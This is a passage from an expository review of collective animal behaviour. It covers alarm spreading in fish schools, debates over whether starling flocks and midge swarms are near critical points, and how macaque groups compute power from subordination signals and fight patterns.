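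The brain recordings suggest a reason. In fish held still before a screen, Yu and colleagues found cells that became more active both when objects moving like glassfish fled and when they disappeared, but not when a smoothly moving object disappeared. Almost half of these cells were in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. A computer program using the activity of the cells that responded to the virtual fish could tell the two styles of swimming apart 73% of the time, but it could tell fleeing from vanishing only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. UC San Diego's *Social Brains Allow Animal Groups to Escape Danger* relates this to the murky water in which the species lives, where a neighbour that darts away soon disappears from view.

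These experiments reveal two things that tracks alone can't. The experiments with virtual fish show that alarm can spread by sight, because a glassfish retreats after seeing its companions leave even when no predator is visible. The recordings suggest a mechanism inside the individual that an analysis of movement could easily miss, because the signal is a neighbour's absence rather than its motion. Yu and colleagues did not switch the cells off, so they have not shown that a glassfish needs them to flee.

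## Long-range correlations and the claim that groups are critical

A startled shiner alarms mainly the fish that see it well, and a starling seems to respond to six or seven neighbours. Influence can still travel much further, because each neighbour passes it on. The correlation length is the distance over which members' deviations from the group average remain related. When it grows in proportion to the size of the group, physicists call the correlation scale-free, because no fixed length describes it. Materials behave this way at a critical point, where a small push can have its largest effect. Researchers have therefore proposed that flocks, swarms and schools are critical, and have made similar claims about macaque fights and ant colonies. If they are right, a threat that one bird notices could affect the whole flock, however large it is.

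### Measuring a flock's correlation length

Cavagna and colleagues made the best-known measurement on their 24 flocks over Rome.

1. Subtract the flock's mean velocity from each bird's velocity to get its fluctuation, **u**ᵢ.
2. For each pair of birds, compute the dot product **u**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ. It is positive if the two deviate in similar directions and negative if they deviate in opposite ones.
3. Average the products of all pairs that are about the same distance r apart. Scaled to start at 1, this average is the correlation function C(r).
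4. Find the distance ξ at which C(r) falls to zero, and take it as the correlation length.
5. Repeat for every flock, and plot ξ against L, the greatest distance between any two birds in the flock.

Suppose four birds fly in a row, 1 metre apart, with sideways fluctuations of 3, 1, −1 and −3. Multiplying the fluctuations of each pair of birds 1 metre apart gives 3, −1 and 3, which average 1.7. At 2 metres both products are −3, and at 3 metres the only product is −9. The average changes sign between 1 and 2 metres.

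The subtraction in step 1 forces this change of sign. Because fluctuations add up to zero, the products of all pairs, including each bird with itself, do too:

Σ **u**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ = | Σ **u**ᵢ |² = 0

A bird's product with itself can't be negative, so the products between different birds must add up to less than zero. In the example, the four birds' products with themselves total 20, and the products between different birds, with each pair counted twice, total −20. If nearby birds agree, distant ones must on average disagree. A zero crossing is therefore not evidence of long-range correlation.

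The distance at which C(r) crosses zero is informative, however. If a starling's deviations were related only to those of birds within 5 metres, C(r) would drop to about zero near 5 metres and stay there, whatever the flock's size. In the real flocks, the crossing distance ξ grew in proportion to the flock's length L (ξ = 0.35 L), from about 3 metres in a flock 9 metres long to about 30 metres in one 86 metres long. Two large regions with opposite deviations filled the whole flock.

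To check the method, the team kept the birds' positions but replaced their fluctuations with random ones correlated over a chosen distance. The crossing stayed close to that distance when it was short, but settled near the value for real birds when the distance was longer than the flock. The measurement therefore shows that correlations extend across the whole flock, but not how far they would extend in a larger one.

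One weakness is that the calculation removes only the mean velocity. The four birds in the example could be part of a rotating row, since each bird's deviation is proportional to its distance from the middle. A flock that rotated or spread out as a whole would also have a crossing that grew with the flock's length.

### Why speeds matter more than headings

Birds' headings can have scale-free correlations even when the flock is far from a critical point. A flock can fly in any direction, so nothing pulls it back to a particular heading. If the headings in a row of 100 birds differ by 10 degrees from end to end, each bird differs from the next by only about 0.1 degrees, and aligning with neighbours barely corrects such a gradual bend. Goldstone's theorem, from physics, shows that the same holds whenever interacting units align in a direction that their rules did not favour. Sideways deviations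 from that direction then have scale-free correlations.

Cavagna and colleagues reply that physicists have proved the theorem only for systems governed by an energy function, and that a flock may not be such a system. Simulations suggest that the theorem's conclusion holds more widely. *Density-Independent Model of Self-Propelled Particles* (Schubring and Ohmann, 2013) simulates points that move at constant speed and align with the points in adjoining Voronoi cells. It reports tentative evidence that the correlation length grows roughly in proportion to the size of the system even when the points are well ordered.

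Correlations in speed are harder to explain. A starling has a usual speed to return to, about 12 metres per second, so a deviation from it should fade within a short distance. But when Cavagna and colleagues repeated the calculation with speeds instead of velocities, the correlation length was 0.36 L. They concluded that criticality was the likelier explanation, and that evolution must have fixed the birds' level of error near its critical value.

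Maximum entropy models also supported the claim that groups are critical. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible combination of the birds' velocities. Of the many models that match a given set of measured averages, it is the one with the highest entropy, which means it assumes the least beyond those averages. The starling model that Castellana and colleagues describe is a maximum entropy model fitted only to the agreement between neighbours. Muñoz (2018), in *Colloquium*, a review of criticality in living systems, reports that such models reproduced the scale-free correlations with the same interaction strength and number of neighbours in flocks of all sizes. The fitted models lay close to their critical point.

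Muñoz also explains why such a fit is weak evidence. These models typically produce patterns on many scales only near their critical point, so fitting them to data with such patterns almost automatically puts them near that point. A shared influence that the model leaves out can also make a system look critical when it isn't.

The flocks' high polarization is a more direct problem. At the critical point of the Vicsek model, order is only beginning to appear, but the polarization of starling flocks is typically above 0.9. In *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021), Cavagna, Culla and colleagues concluded that flocks can't be near an ordinary transition between order and disorder, and so needed another explanation for the speeds.

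### Marginal speed confinement

Most models with variable speeds treat a bird's usual speed v₀ like the resting position of a spring, so the tendency to return grows in proportion to the deviation. The correlation length of speeds is then

ξ = r₁ √(J n / g)

where r₁ is the distance between neighbours, J the strength with which birds imitate each other, n the number of neighbours each bird imitates and g the stiffness of the spring. To double the correlation length, the spring must be a quarter as stiff. Correlations that span a large flock need a very weak spring.

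A weak spring makes small flocks fly too fast. In three dimensions there are more possible velocities at a high speed than at a low one, just as a large sphere has more surface than a small one. Random disturbances therefore tend to raise the speed of the whole flock unless something holds it down. The most likely speed is

s = (v₀ / 2) · (1 + √(1 + 4T / (N g v₀²)))

where T is the strength of the noise and N the number of birds. Suppose T / (N g v₀²) is 0.01 in a flock of 3,000. The flock then flies 1% faster than v₀. In a flock of 10 the same ratio is 3, and the flock flies 2.3 times as fast as v₀, or about 28 metres per second.

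In recordings of real flocks, average speed did not depend on the number of birds. The data, which included new recordings from 2019 and 2020, covered flocks of 10 to 3,000 birds. A spring stiff enough to keep small flocks at a normal speed would make the correlations in large flocks too short.

The 2021 study replaces the spring with what it calls marginal control, which penalizes a bird's speed v by

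V(v) = (λ / v₀⁶) · (v² − v₀²)⁴

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a spring, a bird flying 10% too fast has 10 times as strong a tendency to slow down as one flying 1% too fast. With marginal control, the tendency is more than 1,000 times as strong. Birds can therefore copy small changes in their neighbours' speed almost freely, which lets the changes spread, but they can't drift far from their usual speed.

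In this model, the correlation length of speeds grows as 1/√T as the noise T falls. Lower noise also makes a flock better aligned, so strong alignment and long correlations occur together. Cavagna and colleagues simulated flocks as polarized as real ones and, with a single set of parameters, reproduced both the growth of the correlation length with flock size and the nearly constant average speed.

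The model has a critical point at zero noise, so a flock approaches it by being well ordered, not by balancing between order and disorder. This result removes the main reason for thinking that starlings are poised at an ordinary transition. It does not establish that starlings control their speed this way, because the team chose the simplest formula that could fit and accepts that other mechanisms might fit equally well. A direct test would measure how a single starling returns to its usual speed after small and large disturbances.

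An alarm also need not depend on long-range correlations to spread. Sound travels far through air, although the correlation length of air is very short. Cavagna and colleagues reply that a passing wave leaves each bird flying as before, whereas escaping a falcon requires a lasting change of direction.

### Midges: strong correlation without order

Midge swarms combine strong correlation with almost no order. Males gather at dawn or dusk above a landmark, such as wet ground or cow dung, and wait for females. In *Finite-size scaling as a way to probe near-criticality in natural swarms*, Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2014) reconstructed the flights of midges in wild swarms of about 100 to 600. Polarization averaged about 0.2. Even after the researchers subtracted each swarm's mean velocity, rotation and expansion, the correlation length grew with swarm size.

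They estimated susceptibility from the same fluctuations, scaled so that their average square is 1:

χ = (1/N) · Σ **u**ᵢ · **u**ⱼ, over pairs closer together than ξ

This measure adds up how strongly an average midge's deviation agrees with the deviations of all midges within the correlation length. It would be about 0.1 for insects that ignored each other, and it was 5.6 for the most strongly correlated swarm.

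To find out whether the swarms were near a transition, the team used finite-size scaling, which infers a phase transition from how measured quantities change with group size. In a Vicsek simulation at constant noise, susceptibility peaks near the density at which the points become ordered. The spacing x at which it peaks depends on the number of points:

x_peak − x_c ∝ N^(−1/(3ν))

Here x_c is the critical spacing in an infinitely large group and ν is an exponent estimated from the data. Small groups reach their peak at a wider spacing than large ones. If a group grew but kept the same spacing, it would move away from its peak, and its correlation length would level off.

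Larger wild swarms were packed more tightly, and their correlation length and susceptibility kept rising with size, as if each swarm stayed near its own peak. The fitted critical spacing was 12.5 body lengths. With the fitted exponents, a swarm of 600 midges would have almost five times the susceptibility of a swarm of 100, and its spacing would exceed the critical value by about a fifth as much as the smaller swarm's.

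This is stronger evidence than the starlings provide, because the team measured the spacing directly instead of inferring it from a fitted model. But the points are widely scattered, and Attanasi and colleagues call their exponents far from conclusive. They offer two explanations for the link between size and spacing. Midges might adjust their spacing to the size of the swarm, which would require them to sense how correlated the swarm is. Or a swarm with a given spacing might grow until adding more midges would weaken its correlations.

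In the laboratory, correlations between midges extend only about three body lengths. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo (2026), in *Whodunnit?*, attribute this to the controlled temperature and the absence of breezes and other outside influences. An experiment by van der Vaart and colleagues supports this explanation, because the correlation length became proportional to swarm size when they disturbed laboratory swarms.

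The disturbance could have produced the correlations either by making the midges critical or directly. In *Collective animal motion* (November 2026), Bonilla and González-Albaladejo argue that the experiment does not establish criticality. Simulated midges that ignored each other but were all drawn to the same displaced centre had correlation functions resembling those of wild swarms. Subtracting the mean velocity removes the effect of a push that moves every midge equally, but not that of a gust that reaches one side of the swarm first. The field data may have the same problem, since wild swarms are exposed to wind.

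The same review uses three exponents to compare explanations. Near a critical point, ν describes how fast the correlation length grows, and γ describes how fast the susceptibility grows. The third, z, describes how the time that deviations persist grows with the correlation length. If the correlation length doubles, this time doubles when z is 1 and quadruples when z is 2.

| | ν | γ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
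| Wild midges | 0.35 ± 0.10 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.16 ± 0.12 |
| Vicsek model | 0.75 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Alignment with resistance to sudden turns | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Independent midges around a shared centre | – | – | 1 |
| Vicsek model with an equal pull to the centre from all sides | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Vicsek model with a weaker vertical pull | 0.36 | 0.89 | 1.16 |

The ordinary Vicsek model fits badly, although Attanasi and colleagues used it to interpret their swarms. The last model, which is the reviewers' own, fits best. They weakened its vertical pull because the earlier version produced round swarms, whereas real ones are taller than they are wide. The earlier version already matched ν and γ within the measurement error. Another way of fitting the field data gives z = 1.37, which would favour the model with resistance to sudden turns on that exponent, though not on ν. The exponents are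 therefore more useful for ruling out models than for choosing the best one.

Bonilla and González-Albaladejo acknowledge that direct evidence for the transition in their model is still lacking. The model also can't yet reproduce laboratory swarms. If its midges ignore each other, the swarm has the wrong internal structure, and if they interact, they align too well. The review cites a standard by which a power law should hold over at least a hundredfold range, but the wild swarms contained 69 to 781 midges, which at constant density is only a 2.2-fold range in diameter.

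### Avalanches of turns and startles

The evidence from fish concerns cascades. At a critical point, one event can set off a cascade of any size, and larger cascades are rarer according to a power law. In *Scale-free behavioral cascades and effective leadership in schooling fish*, Múgica, Torrents and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in 40 black neon tetras in a shallow tank. They counted a fish as active in a video frame if it turned by more than a chosen angle. A turning avalanche is an unbroken run of frames in which at least one fish is active. If 1, 3 and 2 fish are active in three successive frames, the avalanche has a duration of 3 frames and a size of 6 (1 + 3 + 2).

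Puy, Gimeno and colleagues (2023), in *Signatures of criticality in turning avalanches of schooling fish*, extended the analysis to schools of 8, 16, 32 and 50. The probability of an avalanche of size S fell roughly as S^(−1.97), so one ten times as large was about a hundred times rarer. The probability of a duration T fell roughly as T^(−2.4). If both power laws are real, the average size of avalanches that last T frames should grow as T^m, with

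m = (2.4 − 1) / (1.97 − 1) ≈ 1.4

The measured value was 1.41. When Múgica and colleagues shuffled the order of each fish's turns, the power laws disappeared and large avalanches became much rarer. The real turns are therefore related, either because the fish influence each other or because they react to the same things.

Puy and colleagues describe their result as a necessary condition for criticality, and other processes can satisfy it too. Muñoz gives the example of a random walk, where someone steps left or right at random and the times taken to return to the starting point follow a power law without any interaction. A few influential fish could also produce the result. In the study by Múgica and colleagues, some fish started more than half of the largest-angle avalanches in which they took part. The researchers then ran a Vicsek simulation with an added leader that turned at random and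 influenced all the other points. This produced power-law avalanches, though with different exponents from those of the fish.

The definition of an avalanche adds some uncertainty, because two unrelated turns at opposite ends of a school count as one avalanche if they overlap in time. Puy and colleagues found that the curves for different school sizes coincided when they adjusted the turning threshold so that avalanches filled 40% of the frames in every school. But they point out that the curves for duration would also coincide if the fish turned independently, so that match alone doesn't show scale-free behaviour.

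Avalanches began almost anywhere in the tank, but big ones tended to start near the corners, where a school has to turn. Schools of 50 had more very large avalanches than the power law predicts. When the researchers counted only avalanches that began in the middle of the tank, this excess disappeared but the power law remained, with the same exponents, so the walls explain the excess but not the power law. De Lamo and colleagues also report that one avalanche tends to trigger others, like aftershocks, for about 250 frames, roughly the time the school takes to swim halfway round the tank. They still interpret the results as a sign of near-critical behaviour.

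In *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish*, Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion about alarm in golden shiners. They started with the schools of 40 that Sosna and colleagues had frightened with Schreckstoff. On a computer, they moved the fish closer together or further apart, recalculated what each fish could see, and simulated how startles would spread. As the fish were moved closer together, the average cascade grew from almost nothing to almost the entire school.

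They defined collective sensitivity as the fraction of the school that startles when two fish start the alarm, minus the fraction that startles when only one does. It is largest near the critical point. Far from that point it is close to zero, because either nearly all the fish respond to both alarms or hardly any respond to either.

| School | Distance to nearest neighbour, in body lengths | Collective sensitivity |
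|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.23 | 0.035 |
| Alarmed | 0.68 | 0.058 |
| Simulated peak | 0.3 to 0.4 | about 0.2 |

In a calm school of 40, a second startled fish adds between one and two fish to the average cascade, compared with about eight at the peak. Real schools are therefore subcritical, so alarms usually die out before spreading far. Fear brings the fish closer to the critical point, but their bodies make it hard for them to reach it.

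Poel and colleagues suggest that staying below the critical point can be an advantage. A more sensitive school is more likely to notice a predator, but it may also waste more energy on false alarms. In their calculations, the best distance from the critical point depends on how dangerous the surroundings are and how often fish startle for no reason.

These results don't contradict the tetra studies, since a school could be near-critical in its turns and subcritical in its alarms. The shiner study has the advantage of locating a transition and placing the real schools relative to it. But the peak comes from simulations at densities the experimenters did not observe. The response to two fish starting a cascade is also simulated, because every recorded cascade began with a single fish.

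### What a sound test needs

Muñoz concluded in 2018 that no biological system had yet provided a "smoking gun" for criticality, and recommended comparing groups of many sizes. Small groups matter as much as large ones, since the speed of small flocks exposed the flaw in the spring model. For midges, the available range of swarm sizes is still too narrow to determine the exponents conclusively.

To support a claim of criticality, the data also have to differ from the results of a demanding null model, which is a simulation or reshuffling that leaves criticality out. Shuffling the turns of fish is too weak a test, because any influence between fish, or a shared reaction to a wall, is enough to make the real data differ from the shuffled data. For starling headings, a better null model is a well-ordered flock far from any critical point, because such a flock already has scale-free correlations.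 For midges, a better null model is a swarm of insects that fly independently in the same gusts of wind.

An experimenter should then vary the control parameter, the condition that moves a group from one phase to the other. Susceptibility should rise to a peak and then fall as the group crosses the transition. Attanasi and colleagues saw it rise as midges packed more tightly but found no maximum, so their data cover only one side of the supposed transition. Shiners may be easier to test. Researchers could gradually crowd calm fish together, startle either one or two of them, and check whether the difference between the two responses grows as the simulations predict. Muñoz finds such experiments especially persuasive when a change in conditions makes the signs of criticality disappear.

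Even if a group is critical, the animals in it may not benefit, because greater sensitivity also has drawbacks. Testing for a benefit would require comparing groups at different distances from the critical point, and recording how often each escapes a real attack and how often it flees when there is no threat.

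## Computing power from fights in macaque groups

Fights between macaques can affect a group for months, while an alarm in a school of shiners ends within seconds. The effects of fights last because the macaques remember who won and signal what they have learned. These signals are Flack's main example of a summary that group members form themselves and then act on. Nearly all the evidence comes from one captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques, 48 of them socially mature, at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in Georgia.

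In *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, Flack (2012) describes observing the group for 156 hours between June and October 1998. She repeatedly scanned the outdoor compound for the start of a fight, followed each fight to its end, and noted who took part and how. She considered a fight over after two minutes without aggression or retreat. Every animal was in view, so her log is much more complete than a log of only the encounters an observer happens to notice.

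### From fights to signals

Whether a macaque wins a fight depends on lasting qualities, such as size, experience and allies, and on temporary ones, such as fatigue. Among the 761 pairs that fought during the study, the outcome changed from one fight to the next 292 times, including 11 times in a single pair.

Once an animal has lost often enough to expect defeat, it signals this by drawing back its lips and baring its teeth. During a fight, the display means that the animal is about to withdraw. When the animal gives it peacefully, as the other approaches or passes by, it is a subordination signal, which means that the sender accepts the lower position and will yield in future disputes. Pairs that use the display peacefully groom each other more and fight less than pairs that use it only in fights.

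Over four months, 704 pairs exchanged peaceful signals, and the direction of signaling reversed in only two pairs, once each. Per pair, signal reversals were more than 100 times rarer than changes in who won fights. Flack concludes that one signal predicts the winner of a fight better than the result of any one earlier fight does. Some fighting continues after a pair starts signaling, so the relationship can reverse if the weaker animal becomes the stronger.

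This stability is partly due to the choice of period. Flack analysed months in which no reversal of signals changed any animal's power score, so the data exclude times of upheaval. The comparison shows that signals change slowly while the group is stable, but not how quickly they adjust when it is unstable.

### Turning signals into power scores

Flack defines an animal's power as the degree of consensus in the group that it can use force successfully. The simplest estimate would be the number of signals it receives, but one timid animal that signals constantly could inflate that number. Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2013), in *A Family of Algorithms for Computing Consensus about Node State*, compare several formulas that also take the senders into account. One of them multiplies the number of signals an animal receives, R, by the entropy of their sources:

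Power = R × H

The entropy H depends on the fraction of signals from each sender. It is 0 if one animal sends every signal, and largest when many animals signal equally often.

Suppose four macaques exchange these signals:

| Receiver | From A | From B | From C | From D | Signals received | Entropy (bits) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.58 | 14.3 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 11 | 12 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
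| C | 0 | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B ranks first by a plain count, having received 12 signals to A's 9. But 11 of B's signals come from D, while all three of the others signal equally to A, so A has almost three times as much power as B. This is consistent with B signaling to A. A simpler formula, the number of signals times the number of senders, also ranks A first, with 27 to B's 24.

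Entropy alone would not be enough, because it is the same whether an animal receives one signal or ten from each of ten others. A weakness of the full formula is that it gives C no power even though D signals to it, on the reasoning that one animal's opinion is not a consensus. The simpler formula gives C a score of 2 and D a score of 0.

Other formulas account for chains of signals. Eigenvector centrality, for example, gives more weight to a signal from an animal that itself receives many. This makes sense if animals judge each other by reputation, but Brush and colleagues found that it could be sensitive to errors in the data. The formulas based on the number of senders, and on how evenly they signal, scored the macaques correctly and were more robust.

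To check the scores, the researchers compared them with records of about 1,000 fights. Animals with higher scores received more requests for help from those already fighting. When they intervened, they used less aggression and received less. The scores predicted these differences best among the most powerful animals, since most of the others had similar scores. A few animals scored far above the rest, which a conventional dominance ranking would not show because it gives only their order.

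### Whether macaques use power

Scientists may be able to calculate a power score that the macaques themselves don't know. Flack's account of collective computation requires that the members use power as a summary, so they must be able to estimate it and must behave differently because of it.

The best evidence is for the signal itself, since both animals in a pair take part in it and relations between them improve afterwards. An animal could also estimate its own power by keeping rough track of how many others signal to it and how often. Estimating others' power is harder because it requires watching the signals between them. Flack reports data suggesting that macaques know roughly where they stand relative to the rest of the group, but in 2012 she and her collaborators were still trying to find out what rule of thumb the animals could be using.

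The most powerful animals also behave as if they know that others are unlikely to attack them. The four with the highest scores, three males and one female, did most of the effective policing, which means stepping into a fight impartially and ending it. An experiment that stopped powerful animals from policing shows that their interventions matter to the group, but it does not show how they or the others judge power.

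A simpler explanation could account for much of this. A macaque that asks a large male for help may remember that he wins fights, without knowing how many others signal to him, and a strong animal may intervene because it is strong. Flack replies that the distribution of power does not map directly onto body size or fighting ability. That makes the simpler explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, since an animal can remember many separate fights without combining them into one score.

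A decisive experiment would change the signals a macaque receives without changing its fights. If a third macaque that had never fought it then treated it with more caution, that observer would have to be using the signals others gave.

### Rules for joining fights

Many fights involve more than two animals, and the log can also be used to study why others join in. *Inductive Game Theory and the Dynamics of Animal Conflict* (DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack, 2010) introduced a method for this. Inductive game theory starts from a record of what the animals did and looks for the rules they seem to follow, whereas ordinary game theory assumes costs and benefits and works out what players should do.

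The researchers used only the list of animals in each of 1,096 fights. For each pair of animals, they measured how much A's presence in one fight changed the chance that B would be in the next:

ΔP(A→B) = [N(B|A) − N_null(B|A)] / N(A)

N(A) is the number of fights that included A, and N(B|A) is the number of times B was in the next fight. N_null(B|A) is the average of N(B|A) over many random shuffles of the order of the fights. Suppose A was in 100 fights and B was in the next fight 30 times. If the shuffles give an average of 20, ΔP is (30 − 20)/100 = 0.10. Subtracting that average removes the cases expected by chance, which are common when B fights often.

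The same calculation works for pairs. ΔP(AB→C) measures how the presence of both A and B changes the chance that C will be in the next fight, and ΔP(A→BC) measures how A's presence changes the chance that B and C will both be there. To find out which kind of rule best explained the fights, the researchers simulated each one:

1. Start a fight between two animals chosen at random.
2. Use the measured values of ΔP as the probabilities that the members of this fight prompt each other animal, or each pair, to join or avoid the next one.
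3. Combine conflicting prompts in one of two ways. Under an AND rule, an animal joins only if every relevant prompt favours joining. Under an OR rule, one is enough.
4. Continue until fewer than two animals join, then start again with a new pair.

The rules produced very different fights.

| Who prompts whom | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| One animal prompts another | Fights stay small | Fights stay small |
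| Two animals prompt a third | Fight sizes match the real ones | Fights engulf the group |
| One animal prompts two others | Fights engulf the group | Fights engulf the group |

Only the cautious rule in which two animals prompt a third came close to the real distribution of fight sizes, though it produced slightly too few fights of ten or more. DeDeo and colleagues infer that a macaque decides whether to fight by remembering which animals were in the last fight together, rather than by reacting to a single troublemaker. The rule fitted animals of intermediate power best, and the most and least powerful may follow other rules.

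In larger fights, the average group member received more contact aggression, such as biting and wrestling, and more redirected aggression, in which a fighter turns on a third party.

To check whether the particular pairs mattered, the researchers reassigned the values of ΔP at random. Before this change, correlations between the simulation and the real data ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 across five statistics, such as how often each animal fought. Afterwards, none was above 0.20. The precise values mattered less, since the simulation still reproduced much of the group's behaviour when each animal had only five possible responses to a pair (strongly avoid, avoid, ignore, join and strongly join).

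The main weakness is the small amount of data. The 48 animals form 1,128 pairs, so the best rule has more than 50,000 values of ΔP, estimated from only 1,096 fights. DeDeo and colleagues report that the better fit justifies the extra complexity, and they did not adjust the values to match the fight sizes. But Lee and colleagues later found that many different sets of values produce the same distribution of fight sizes. The distribution is therefore weak evidence for any particular set of values, and the reassignment test is stronger evidence that specific pairs matter.

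Shuffling the fights also does not control for every common cause. If A, B and C rest in the same corner for an hour, they may appear in successive fights because they are close together. The calculation does not include the animals' locations, so it would count these appearances as responses to earlier fights.

### Compressing fights into groups

A macaque is unlikely to remember thousands of pairs. Bryan Daniels, who led a study of this problem, asked how little an individual needs to remember to predict future events well, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Sparse code of conflict in a primate society* (2012), Daniels, Krakauer and Flack used sparse coding, a method from neuroscience.

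Sparse coding is a method for finding a small set of building blocks so that each observation is approximately the sum of a few of them. Here, an observation is a list of 48 ones and zeros showing which animals were in a fight, and a building block is a set of animals that often fight together. Suppose the fights in a small group include ABC, ABCD, EF and ABCEF. Two building blocks, ABC and EF, describe three of these exactly and miss only D in the other. Someone who remembers the two blocks can recall most of what happened without remembering every fight.

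Lee and colleagues reduced the real fights to about 12 such groups, each with one to five members. Some animals belonged to several groups, and others to none. They then looked for rules by which one group's presence in a fight affected whether another group, or a single animal, appeared in the next. Twelve groups can have only about 700 links of this kind, compared with more than 50,000 from pairs to individuals. The smaller model fitted reasonably well. As in the earlier study, it contained more cases of two animals prompting a third than chance would produce, but it also revealed kinds of rule that the earlier study had not considered.

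Sparse coding shows that a much smaller memory could be enough to anticipate many fights, but not that macaques divide their companions into these groups. An experimenter could test this by checking whether an animal that sees one member of a group fighting starts to watch the others.

### Distance from a critical point

Small changes in one animal's behaviour might have large effects on how fights spread, as they would in a system near a critical point. But physicists define critical points for infinitely large systems, and researchers had only one group of 48 mature macaques and could not measure how behaviour changed with group size. *Control of critical behavior in a small-scale social system* (Daniels, Krakauer and Flack, 2016) therefore combines two measures that make sense for a small group.

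The first is Fisher information, which measures how quickly a set of probabilities changes as some condition changes. The researchers calculated it from a maximum entropy model of who takes part in a fight:

P(**x**) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ + h Σ xᵢ )

Here xᵢ is 1 if animal i takes part and 0 otherwise. The numbers Jᵢⱼ make the model match how often each animal and each pair fought, and h represents extra agitation that affects every animal equally. It is 0 for the real group. If s is the size of a fight, the Fisher information about h is

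F = d⟨s⟩/dh = ⟨s²⟩ − ⟨s⟩²

where the angle brackets mean an average. F is therefore both the rate at which the average fight grows with agitation and the variance of fight sizes. If every fight had six participants, F would be 0. If half had two and half had ten, the average would still be six but F would be 16, because a little agitation would shift the balance from small fights to large ones. Dividing F by the number of animals gives the susceptibility.

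High sensitivity alone is not evidence of a critical point, because F would peak even if the animals ignored each other, at the level of agitation where each was about as likely to join a fight as not. The second measure, instability, shows whether a disturbance spreads. In a branching model, each animal that has just joined a fight has some probability of drawing in each of the others. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate R₀, roughly the number of others that one animal draws in after joining. When R₀ is above 1, a small fight tends to grow.

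Both models reproduced the distribution of fight sizes, but a model in which animals joined independently did not. The group was about twice as sensitive to agitation as it would have been if its members had fought equally often but independently. The researchers then made some of the simulated animals fight continuously and measured the sensitivity of the rest. Sensitivity peaked when, on average, three to five animals were fighting continuously, or two or three if they were the most influential ones. The number of continuously fighting animals needed to reach this peak is the group's distance from the critical point.

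The most influential animals tended to be among the weakest tenth of the group. Daniels and colleagues therefore suggest that powerful animals could move the group away from the critical point by protecting weak ones. They also suggest that moving closer to that point might help a group reorganize when conditions become uncertain, but they have no evidence that macaques adjust their distance from it for this purpose.

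The distance to instability is easier to interpret as a number of animals than in units of h, but deciding whether three to five animals is a small distance would require comparison with other groups. In the branching model, adding enough activity always makes the group unstable, so only the size of the distance is informative. Nobody has made real macaques fight continuously to test whether the sensitivity of the others peaks as predicted.

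Muñoz's objection that maximum entropy models tend to end up near their critical points also applies here. Daniels and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated animals that fought independently, and it correctly found no raised sensitivity. This shows that the method does not invent interactions where none exist, but it does not test whether the method exaggerates the effect of real ones. The branching model leaves out deterrence, in which one animal's presence keeps another away. *Collective memory in primate conflict implied by temporal scaling collapse* also infers from the length of fights that fights depend on more memory than such models assume.

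DeDeo and colleagues studied how one fight affects the next, while Daniels and colleagues studied who joins the same fight. The finding that macaques respond to pairs therefore need not conflict with the two models, which describe one animal prompting another. Within fights, Daniels and colleagues found no significant patterns among three animals beyond those that pairs explained, though they note that there were too few fights to detect weak ones. Models based on pairs also reproduce the distribution of fight sizes, so that distribution can't show that fights grow because macaques respond to pairs of opponents.

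### How conflicts of interest can help

Power scores depend on each pair of animals judging correctly which of them is stronger. Each would rather be dominant, and Brush, Krakauer and Flack (2018) use a theoretical model in *Conflicts of interest improve collective computation of adaptive social structures* to argue that this conflict of interest can make the result more accurate.

The model follows Flack's division of collective computation into two stages. In the first, accumulation, two animals fight repeatedly, and each gathers evidence about which is stronger. The model treats this as a leaky integrator, a running total that rises or falls with each noisy piece of evidence and gradually loses older evidence. Neuroscientists use the same device to model how a brain chooses between two options. When the total reaches a threshold, the animal decides which of the two is dominant. In the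 second stage, aggregation, a formula combines the decisions of all pairs into power scores. The researchers then measure accuracy as the mutual information between these scores and the animals' true fighting abilities, which are known because the model sets them.

Conflicts of interest improved accuracy, and all the animals benefited. Inverse quotes the researchers' explanation that these conflicts make the animals more stubborn, so they take longer to decide. Suppose the stronger of two animals wins each fight 70% of the time. If the loser of the first fight gives in, the pair correctly identifies the stronger animal 70% of the time. If they judge by the majority of five fights, they are right 84% of the time, and with nine fights, 90%. The second stage then has more accurate pair decisions to combine.

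The advantage comes from the extra evidence, so cooperative animals could gain the same advantage without conflict by waiting longer before deciding. Waiting also has drawbacks, and changing their size in the model changes the distribution of power. Krakauer, quoted by the Santa Fe Institute (2018), suggests that brains and animal groups may share more than these two stages, because the components of both may have strong preferences that affect how readily they change their behaviour.

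No experiment has yet compared groups with stronger and weaker conflicts of interest. Researchers don't know the true fighting abilities of real macaques, so they can't measure accuracy in the same way. Mutual information would be just as high if the scores ranked the animals in exactly the wrong order.

### Subgroup size in spider monkeys

The spider monkey study in Yucatán applies inductive game theory to a second species and a different output, the sizes of foraging subgroups. The researchers calculated ΔP between consecutive 20-minute records for both the presence and the absence of each monkey.

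Each simulated monkey added up the significant influences on it. It was present in the next record if the total exceeded a threshold U, absent if the total was below a negative threshold, and otherwise stayed as it was. A low U therefore made monkeys easy to persuade to join. To measure how well the subgroups suited the food supply, the researchers inspected 487 trees every two weeks for a year and calculated the transfer entropy from fruit abundance to subgroup size. For the real monkeys, it was only about 0.05 bits.

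Simulated subgroups had realistic sizes when U was 0.4 or higher. Simulations matched the fruit supply better than the real monkeys did only at lower values, between 0.01 and 0.4. *Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics* warns that at very low thresholds the subgroups settle at a constant size. Because the fruit index is also constant for two weeks at a time, subgroup size and the index can appear more closely related than they are.

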